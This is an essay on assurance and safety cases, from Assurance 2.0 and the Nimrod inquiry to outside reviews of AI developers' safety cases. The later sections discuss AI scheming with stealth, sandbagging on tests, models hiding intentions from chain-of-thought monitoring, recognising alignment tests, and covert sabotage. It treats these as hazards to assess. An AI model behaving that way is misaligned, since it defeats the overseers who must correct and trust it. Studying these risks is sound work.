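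Our hospital could run the tool for a few months without showing staff its alerts, then compare its scores with later diagnoses. If the tool does well, the new figures replace the vendor's and resolve the defeater. Otherwise the hospital could retrain the tool, narrow the claim to wards where it works, or not use it.

### Assurance 2.0

An obvious weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them want them to succeed. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, point out that the people who judge the evidence and reasoning are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments that support what one already believes. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on safety-critical software for decades, designed a stricter method partly to counter this. They introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020)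 and worked it out in detail in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022).

In most assurance cases, the sub-claims strongly suggest the claim above them but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that every such step hides an unnamed doubt. They want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. This usually takes an extra "side-claim" that states what would otherwise go unsaid:

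side-claim and all sub-claims → claim

For the sepsis tool, the side-claim at the top of the argument is that the hospital has identified every serious harm. Once that claim is written down, someone has to defend it, although writing it down doesn't make it true.

Each step in the argument must be one of five kinds. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, such as by replacing "safer" with "fewer deaths from sepsis and no rise in other deaths". Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as the hospital did with its four sub-claims. Calculation works out one claim from others. For example, if the tool flags 80% of patients with sepsis and staff respond in time to 90% of those alerts, then 72% of patients with sepsis get a timely response. Substitution infers a claim about one thing from a claim about another, such as the tool's accuracy at this hospital from its accuracy at other hospitals. Evidence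 incorporation connects evidence to a claim about what someone measured.

Bloomfield and Rushby insist on separating what someone measured from what the measurement is useful for. The vendor measured an AUC at three hospitals, but the useful claim is that the tool will flag most of this hospital's patients with sepsis. Anyone who merges the two is likely to overlook the objection that mattered for the Epic model.

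#### Theories

A substitution step often needs specialist knowledge that the people writing the argument don't have. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from the NASA researcher Michael Holloway, in which a teenager, Jon, asks his father whether a friend, Tim, may drive him to a game. Jon could argue that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely and has nothing unusual going on in his life. But the father may wonder whether these are the right four points and whether they are enough. Answering this would take research on young drivers, which neither of them can do on the spot.

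In Assurance 2.0, specialists would develop a separate "theory" of young men's driving safety, with its own evidence and reviewers. Jon would cite it and argue only that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim. Likewise, statisticians could develop a theory of when a medical prediction tool keeps its accuracy at a new hospital. The theory might require that the original and new hospitals define sepsis the same way, treat similar patients and record blood tests equally promptly. These conditions become side-claims that our hospital has to support with its own evidence. Many hospitals could use the same theory, so it would be worth reviewing thoroughly.

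#### Weighing evidence

For evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures, which are formulas for how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. They are close relatives of the likelihood ratio. One popular measure, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

(P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) / (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

The measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the evidence is irrelevant. A test that 90% of trustworthy systems and 60% of untrustworthy ones pass scores 0.30/1.50 = 0.2. A document that 99% of trustworthy systems and 95% of untrustworthy ones can produce scores 0.04/1.94, or about 0.02. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually expect anyone to calculate these figures. They think a rough judgement of low, medium or high is enough to make assessors ask whether an untrustworthy system could have produced the same evidence.

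This question can expose a badly worded claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a test report stating that a system passed a certain number of tests. Almost any system will eventually pass that many if failures along the way are ignored, so the claim should be that the system passed them in succession, with no other failures.

#### Searching for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between an undercutting defeater, which shows that the evidence doesn't justify the claim, and a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim is false. The objection that the vendor measured accuracy elsewhere undercuts the hospital's claim, while poor results from its own wards would rebut it. Authors should look for both systematically. They can go through typical objections to each of the five kinds of step, or write an opposing assurance case that the system is unsafe. They record every defeater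 they find and how they resolved it, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can read the answer.

Some engineers express confidence in an argument as the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found, so an argument with eight of its ten defeaters resolved would score 8|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) traces this method to Goodenough and colleagues. The score doesn't reflect how much each defeater matters, and an author can raise it by resolving ten trivial variations of the same doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to judge how diligently people searched for defeaters and whether their method has a good record.

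#### When to stop

The search for doubts ends when the argument is "indefeasible", meaning that nobody has a credible doubt left that would change the decision. Some doubts always remain. For example, engineers may design a system to survive any two faults and have good reasons to expect no more than two, but a third is still possible. They then estimate how likely a third fault is and how bad it would be, and either change the design or record that they accept the risk.

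No one can be sure of having met this demanding standard. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a justification is no longer indefeasible if there may be doubts its authors don't know about, but authors cannot list such doubts. Someone has to judge whether the search for doubts was thorough enough. The method makes that judgement easier to question because reviewers can see what the authors considered.

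Confidence in the whole argument can also be expressed as a number. If the argument rests on 20 independent claims, each 99% certain, the chance that they are all true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. But Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier proposals for such calculations and found that each could give implausible results, even on slightly altered versions of its authors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore calculate a probability only after they have judged the argument sound. They published a new method for doing this in December 2025, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

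Few practitioners seem to use any of this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about AI and cyberattacks, mentions a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence. The paper also leaves open whether calculating the final probability is worth the effort.

### Adapting the method to AI

An assurance case is supposed to set out reasons for confidence that already exist in a system's design. For example, an engineer can explain why a shutdown system trips at 500 degrees by pointing to the circuit or code that makes it do so. Nobody designs the inner workings of a machine-learning model this way, because they emerge from training. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that constructing such reasons afterwards may be impossible. AI safety cases therefore rely heavily on tests and on safeguards outside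 the model.

#### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues at the University of York offer a framework for the whole system, called the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It has four parts. One is an ethical argument about how safety trades off against values such as fairness and autonomy, and another covers the system in its setting, including human oversight and backup equipment. The other two cover the model itself, one for models trained for a specific purpose and one for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Our hospital would need the general-purpose part only if its tool used such a model.

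The parts of a safety argument have to connect. Habli and colleagues describe an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that it might recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developers can penalise the model for such advice during training. A reader should be able to trace the penalty back to the hazard and see from the test results whether the penalty worked.

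The framework is useful mainly because it shows where an argument has gaps. If a developer had an excellent argument about its model but nothing about the ward, one branch of its safety argument would be empty. But Habli and colleagues only illustrate the framework with examples. They don't test whether it makes systems safer, and they acknowledge that robust evidence of this is lacking for safety cases in general.

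#### Arguments about the most capable models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are used in many settings and for many tasks. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues sketched how a developer could still argue that releasing one is safe enough. In their example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the objective is to keep the probability of it causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million per year.

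No developer could show this by direct observation, because by the rule of three it would take about 30 million independent years without such an event. The sketch instead uses an "inability argument", which holds that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Experts first agree on red lines, which are abilities a model would need to do such harm. The developer then presents tests showing that the model hasn't crossed any of these lines. The evidence also includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, reports from outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release.

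The tests can show at most that the model failed certain tasks. To reach the objective, the developer also needs to argue that the experts thought of every dangerous ability, that the testers tried hard enough and that the model didn't deliberately underperform. Each of these claims is a good place to look for a defeater. The sketch allows for a year's expected improvement in the tools people use with the model and for a certain amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such an argument would be sound.

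An inability argument stops working once a model becomes able to cause catastrophic harm. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its abilities to cause such harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

#### Developers' policies and reports

Leading AI developers have adopted parts of this approach. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that defines thresholds for dangerous abilities and sets out what the company will do if a model reaches them. Buhl and colleagues stress that in a safety case, the developer must show that it followed its framework and also explain why following it makes this model safe enough, for instance why the thresholds are in the right place.

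The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain thresholds. The company had already published a study of dangerous abilities in its models. Bloomfield and Rushby write on their web page *Assurance 2.0* that the study is organised as a safety case but follows no specific method, and that an outside group has since used their method to review it.

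Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, argues that there is a very low but not negligible risk of its model Claude Opus 4 causing a catastrophe by committing sabotage of its own accord. Its two general reasons are that the model doesn't appear to have consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Because Anthropic doesn't consider these reasons sufficient, it also examines the most plausible routes to harm one by one. This is decomposition, and a sceptic will object that the list of routes may be incomplete.

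European regulators also encourage such arguments. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) commit to justifying why the remaining risks of their most powerful models are acceptable, and to stating the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) criticises the frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby had read by the end of that year. In an aircraft, a component that engineers can't fully trust usually has a separate, simpler one to guard it. The AI companies mostly tried to make the model misbehave and then adjusted the same model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They also thought the companies drew the boundary of the system too narrowly, leaving out users, organisations and the infrastructure that delivers updates, so a safety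 argument about the model alone would not answer this criticism.

### What rules and goals ask of people

Under a rule-based regime, a regulator or standards body decides in advance what is good enough. The developer has to comply and keep proof of compliance. The assessor checks the proof against the rule and needs little knowledge of why the rule exists. A developer who complies fully with a bad rule can still build something dangerous.

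Under a goal-based regime, the regulator states the outcome, and the developer works out how to achieve it and what evidence would show that it has been achieved. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer convinces someone otherwise. The assessor has to understand the argument, look closely at the parts that matter most and notice what is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish with a "sentencing statement", which is hard to write without having read the argument. In it, assessors explain in their own words how they understand the system, what they think of the argument and what they have decided.

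I don't think goals are always better than rules. Bishop and colleagues favour goals but accept that rules work well where the technology is stable and people have long experience of it. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to build software to its specification, which engineers guard against mainly with code reviews, analysis and testing. The failures came earlier, when people decided what could go wrong and what the system had to do about it. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt properly with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger the system that pushed the nose down. This suggests using rules for work that engineers repeat from one system to the next, and structured arguments to address the hazards of a new one.

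Regulating by goals also demands more of the regulator. New York's enforcement staff missed most of the potential violations in documents whose contents the city had prescribed. They would have found it much harder to assess 50 pages of reasoning by a company that knew its product far better than they did. The developer also chooses the evidence, and can pick whatever looks best. Bishop and colleagues point out that one safety case can combine goals, standards and an examination of known weaknesses, and a regulator could require all three.

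### How templates help, and how the checklist returns

Writing an assurance case from scratch is slow, and much of the reasoning is the same across systems, so authors can start from a template, which is a piece of argument with blanks to fill in. A template might contain the claim "requirements for *x* are correct", along with the sub-claims and evidence needed to support it. The author replaces *x* with the name of a system. Our hospital could take a template for clinical warning tools and fill in its own wards, software and test results. Clarissa, a set of software tools for Assurance 2.0, can assemble parts of an argument automatically from a library.

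Templates can also improve the quality of safety arguments, because dozens of specialists may examine a widely used template, while perhaps only the developer and one regulator will read an argument written for a single system. A small hospital would probably forget fewer hazards with a good template than without one.

But filling in a template is much like completing a checklist. A template for warning tools would have a place for evidence of accuracy, and a hurried author could fill it with the vendor's brochure. The finished diagram would look like one that took months of work. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can degenerate into a bureaucratic paper exercise. The official review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had highlighted this problem.

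Bloomfield and Rushby try to prevent this by making templates part of a theory. In many other tools, a template is just a diagram, and anyone who copies it has to justify the argument afresh. Their templates come with a justification and with conditions that must be met before use. An assessor doesn't need to re-examine the general reasoning and can concentrate on whether it applies to the system being assessed.

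The arrangement saves effort, but it also concentrates the risk in those conditions. "The tool suits the local population" is easy to tick because, unlike "the tool flagged at least 70% of the last 200 patients with sepsis at this hospital", it doesn't specify a result that would count as failure. The Clarissa software also treats a step as accepted unless someone attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and Rushby chose this default so that critics would have to state specific objections, but it makes a step nobody has read look the same as one that several experts have examined and approved.

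## Do safety arguments hold up when outsiders examine them?

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Several organisations had signed off the Nimrod's safety case, which was finished the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, became the standard warning about safety arguments that nobody examines properly.

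### What the Nimrod safety case missed

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct inside the fuselage. Engineers had created the danger in three stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, adding to the hot-air system in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. From 2002, regulations required military aircraft to have safety cases, which were meant to identify such hazards before they caused an accident. Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

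The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the regulator that the Ministry of Defence set up after the review, compares the safety case with the real aircraft:

| In the safety case | In the aircraft |
| --- | --- |
| A system detects and suppresses fires in the compartment | The compartment had neither detection nor suppression |
| The hot duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
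| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 |

People who flew or maintained Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors. But none of those at the aircraft's home base helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use one computer terminal at a site belonging to the manufacturer, BAE Systems.

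BAE did the first two phases of the work. According to Haddon-Cave, it left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed XV230, and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many remained. The ministry's project team failed to read BAE's reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". The defence company QinetiQ was supposed to provide independent advice, but it signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a box-ticking exercise.

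Similar complaints had come up several years earlier at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, and called them "invaluable" in a speech eight years later (Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The review recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It also recommended keeping them short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename them "risk cases" and define them as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The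 ministry didn't adopt the new name. Its manual still defines a safety case as a compelling argument that a system is safe, and acknowledges that many have been just collections of evidence with no argument connecting it.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

The proposed change of name addressed the problem of confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that setting out to show that a system is safe invites this bias. Engineers already try to build safe systems, so if they also write the argument for safety, they will mostly repeat what they have already thought of. Leveson argues that safety specialists add something only when they try to show that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod team's behaviour fits this argument well, because they believed they were documenting something they already knew.

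Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can search for defeaters, as Assurance 2.0 requires, although the people who choose which doubts to record also want the project to succeed. Authors can also commission a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe. This is harder to do half-heartedly than a list of doubts, because a reader can compare the two arguments and their evidence. Or they can bring in outsiders to try to prove the system unsafe. The Nimrod had an outside adviser too, so outsiders help only if they read the argument and know how to attack it. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, has warned that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can challenge one.

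Reviewers who set out to prove a system unsafe are also biased. They will find gaps in almost any argument, because no argument about a complicated system is complete. A decision-maker can't tell from a long list of gaps whether to stop a release, so reviewers also have to establish which gaps could change the decision.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026 a team of outsiders tried this on an AI safety case, and described the results in Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued in a 2025 paper that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

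1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as shown by its results on test tasks.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The second premise is fairly robust because it holds if the model lacks even one of the abilities. The first has no similar margin for error, and if it is false, the test results don't matter much.

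Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified what its main claim meant before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the paper, helped design, so the review isn't a neutral test of that method.

The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns, so that they wouldn't just adopt each other's views. They then checked its scope and logic, drew up their own model of the system, and worked out how the system could cause harm. After that, they weighed the evidence, searched for exceptions to DeepMind's premises, and wrote counter-cases.

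#### Missing definitions

Many of the problems were in the main claim. DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm". Elsewhere the company had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide what counts. The reviewers objected that nobody can check a claim without knowing what it covers, and adopted their own threshold of a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

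It was also unclear whether the argument covered the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and safeguards. The argument applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Chrome. A harmful change to one of those products could affect people worldwide, so evidence that justifies the narrower use might be far too weak for the wider one.

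DeepMind also did not explain when the argument would stop holding. Developers want their models to understand their situation better, because this makes them more useful. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind was therefore working to create some of the abilities that the argument assumed the model lacked. They wanted the safety case to specify what model behavior would invalidate the argument.

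#### Harm without stealth

DeepMind supported its first premise by comparing the model with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm to a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill to do such harm. The paper labelled this support as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion, which they considered an intuitive analogy. The two sources cited for the claim about situational awareness support a weaker claim, that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

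Barrett and colleagues then looked for real events that contradicted the premise. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million. In each case a single change got past ordinary controls, without stealth, into a system that could do enormous damage.

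The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike examples aren't conclusive. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, though the damage from the CrowdStrike update exceeded it. Both events were accidents, but a saboteur could disguise a harmful change as a mistake. DeepMind could also reply that neither event significantly harmed humanity. It hadn't specified how severe "severe harm" has to be, so it's unclear whether the CrowdStrike update refutes the premise.

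#### What the tests supported

For the second premise, the reviewers separated what the tests had measured from what DeepMind wanted to conclude. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably match the most skilled humans at stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They rated the evidence on situational awareness the same way. The safety case depended on the broader claims about real use, so this is a problem of construct validity.

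The reviewers had tried scoring the evidence with likelihood ratios, a technique Bloomfield recommends. They published only verbal ratings because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as independent. The two scorers thought the exercise had forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find the results directly useful.

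#### Three counter-cases

In the first counter-case, the reviewers argued that the tests couldn't justify the conclusion. They said DeepMind hadn't ruled out "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability. They also said the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and the tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. Drawing on experience in other industries, they argued that observing a model's behaviour can't by itself provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

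The second counter-case was against the comparison with employees. An AI system can work faster than people and on a much larger scale, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Together they may produce more output than anyone can check. The human overseers may be tired, rushed or too ready to trust the machine. DeepMind had raised some of these doubts itself, but hadn't specified what its oversight involved.

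The third was that testing the product isn't enough to justify releasing it. Makers of aircraft and medical devices also have to show that they have sound development processes and a competent organisation.

#### How much the criticism matters

None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers held the argument to the standard they would apply to a release decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. It may have been only a research exercise, in which case some gaps are unsurprising. The demand for proof that a model isn't sandbagging may also be impossible to meet at present.

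The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument at all and for releasing its tests. They thought the argument's structure was clear and the tests were thoughtful. They found DeepMind unusually open about ways its argument could fail, though it hadn't explained why the remaining risks were acceptable. They thought the shortcomings reflected the state of the whole field.

Closer contact with DeepMind would have made the review more efficient. The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information that the company may already have had. If they had been able to go back and forth with the company, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing parts.

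### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an American research organisation that tests what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, an internal team's critique of it, and other unpublished material, and answered questions in writing and in calls.

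METR's most useful tool was a checklist of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm. Some concerned the model's "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading this text for signs of bad intentions. A model penalised in training for writing down such intentions may learn to leave them out without changing what it does. Anthropic first replied that the amount of this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had accepted the completed checklist or seen only the published report would have missed this.

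METR agreed that the risk was low but still disagreed with some of the final version. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought the model might not need to write anything down to conceal a simple motive or recognise a test. If so, its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final review listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic's revisions account for much of the difference, but some of the remaining issues were new, so the totals don't show exactly how many Anthropic fixed.

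Even this review depended a good deal on trust. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models, and it interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, but made no changes.

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's arguments in 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again objected to some of the reasoning. METR thought the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, and knew of some minor misbehaviour the tests had missed. It also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own, since Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees. METR was uncertain whether to accept the claim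 that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from an alignment assessment.

In the same review, METR disclosed that one of Anthropic's experiments was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out a hidden task. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but this time it found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. The argument again relied on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen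 only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

| Anthropic's argument | Did METR accept the conclusion? | Did METR think the report supported it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Yes, with three significant issues |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Yes | Mostly, but several sub-claims were weak |
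| Automated research, Opus 4.6 | Yes | No |

METR agreed with Anthropic three times, but its support varied considerably. An assessor can reject an argument and still believe its conclusion. This matters because a company that reaches the right conclusion by unreliable reasoning may reach the wrong one for its next model.

In the sabotage review of Opus 4.6, METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is legitimate evidence, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when it decided to release the model. It also resembles the reasoning that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", and a few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Unlike the Nimrod team, which used the aircraft's record as a reason not to look, METR examined the argument and then used the model's record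 as one piece of evidence.

Developers mostly decide whether to seek outside reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request one for the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report when Zvi Mowshowitz commented on that report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and urged the Trust to request a review next time.

### The form without the engineering

Safety engineers have a broader complaint about how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the researchers borrowed the name and basic idea but left out most of the engineering. Influential papers recommend safety cases for AI because dangerous industries already use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this reason applies only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods.

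The biggest gap in AI safety arguments is that they don't cover the whole life of a system. AI researchers tend to write a safety case for a finished model just before release, and to argue that it is safe because tests didn't find anything bad. Aircraft makers test too, but they consider an aircraft safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. An equivalent argument for an AI model would include what the developer left out of the training data, which designs it rejected as too risky, and how it will monitor the model after release.

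Much of this work happens before anyone writes an argument. Engineers identify hazards and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the others. A hazard log records what they did about each one, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case then explains and justifies these decisions. Feakins and colleagues warn that without those decisions, a company could end up with the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave condemned.

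They also found mistakes in how the borrowed methods were used. In one published argument, a claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence was enough. An influential paper recommended reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although Haddon-Cave had meant risk cases to replace safety cases and the Ministry of Defence had rejected them.

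The criticism is persuasive when it recommends habits that AI developers could adopt right away, such as keeping a hazard log. It is less clear how much its other recommendations would help, because developers don't design a model's abilities the way engineers design an aircraft. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods used in other industries may not work well for AI. They illustrate their approach with a sample argument assembled from published research, but haven't tested the approach on a real release.

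Others doubt that AI companies will write rigorous safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that it would be extremely difficult to produce a convincing argument that a very powerful system is safe in the time available, and that a company racing competitors probably wouldn't stop for lack of one. Greenblatt also worries, as Leveson does, about how arguing for safety affects people's thinking, and would prefer that developers concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This answers the worry about people's thinking better than the doubt about companies, because a sound method doesn't give a company more time or a reason to hold back.

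### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers about safety cases offered opinions or explained how to write them, but didn't test whether they worked. The best-known figure in their favour, the fall in reportable offshore accidents after the Piper Alpha disaster, has no comparison group.

Another kind of evidence is how widely engineers use the method. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. This shows that the method is popular, or compulsory, but not that it works. Haddon-Cave's opinion is only one expert's judgement, but it counts for more because he had seen safety cases fail so badly that he might easily have recommended abolishing them.

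Evidence that safety arguments fail outside examination is easier to find than evidence that they hold up. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, Britain's workplace safety regulator has found real safety cases that contained assertions in place of reasoning, relied on unstated assumptions or overlooked major hazards. The Authority also warns that a safety case reduces risk only if someone acts on what it reveals.

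It would be hard to get better evidence from accident records because the worst accidents are rare. Suppose a kind of disaster happens on average once every 20 years. If a country introduces safety cases and they have no effect, the chance of 20 years without such a disaster is still 37%. If they halve the risk, the chance is 61%. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, enough to raise the probability that safety cases halve the risk from 50% to 62%. Surgeons, by contrast, could run a controlled trial of their checklist because complications are common enough to count.

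Researchers could get results sooner by testing the reviewers. They could take a sound safety case, plant serious errors in some copies, such as a reference to a fire suppression system that doesn't exist, and count how many errors different review teams find. This would show whether a team with four person-months and no inside access catches more errors than one with two weeks and the company's internal documents, though it wouldn't show that safety cases save lives.

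## How does an assessment built on concrete scenarios work?

Assessors can start from a situation, such as a doctor showing a patient a risk score, and work out what could go wrong for each person in it. A safety argument starts instead from a claim that somebody wants to support. Z-Inspection, the best-documented scenario-based method, grew out of a university project that began in late 2018, in which computer scientists were trying to apply the European guidelines for trustworthy AI to a real system. They could check its technical properties but didn't know enough about medicine or ethics to judge what those properties meant for people, so they brought in doctors, lawyers and philosophers. The group became an international network of volunteers.

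In *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) contrast the method with "static ethical checklists". When they tried ALTAI, the questionnaire based on the guidelines, many of its questions didn't fit. For example, it asks at length about cyberattacks, but the devices they were assessing had no internet connection. They still think ALTAI is a good way to find areas that deserve a closer look.

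### Choosing the team

Z-Inspection has three phases, called set-up, assess and resolve. During set-up, the team settles who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results and whether anyone important is missing. It also decides which parts of the system and which settings to cover.

Vetter and colleagues recommend a team of 10 to 20 people. Their example team has 15: a leader, someone to keep the minutes, two of the system's owners (the people responsible for developing it or for using it in their organisation), three experts in the field, three technical experts, two ethicists, two lawyers and one representative of the users. Nobody in the example represents the people the system affects, such as patients, although the paper lists that role among those a team needs.

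The team also checks for conflicts of interest. After assessing a product already on sale, the network decided to keep outside vendors off the team, and in some assessments only the owners may communicate with the vendor. Keeping vendors off the team excludes the people with the most obvious financial motive, but the owners usually want a good result too. Mökander discusses Z-Inspection as an auditing procedure, though a strict audit would not let the owners help judge their own system.

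### From scenarios to recommendations

The assess phase begins with workshops where the owners present the system and answer questions. The team then writes socio-technical scenarios, which describe how particular people would use the system in a particular setting. A template covers what the system is for, whom it affects directly and indirectly, what each of them hopes for and worries about, and what field tests have shown.

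Vetter and colleagues noticed that a system's owners tended to control the description of how people would use it, even when they had little experience of its wider effects. The team therefore asks owners for precise claims and evidence for each. It can organise these with Claims-Arguments-Evidence, a notation engineers use for assurance cases. Sometimes good evidence supports both sides of a disagreement. When experts disagreed about a tool for detecting skin cancer, the discussion led its owners to rethink the tool's main goal.

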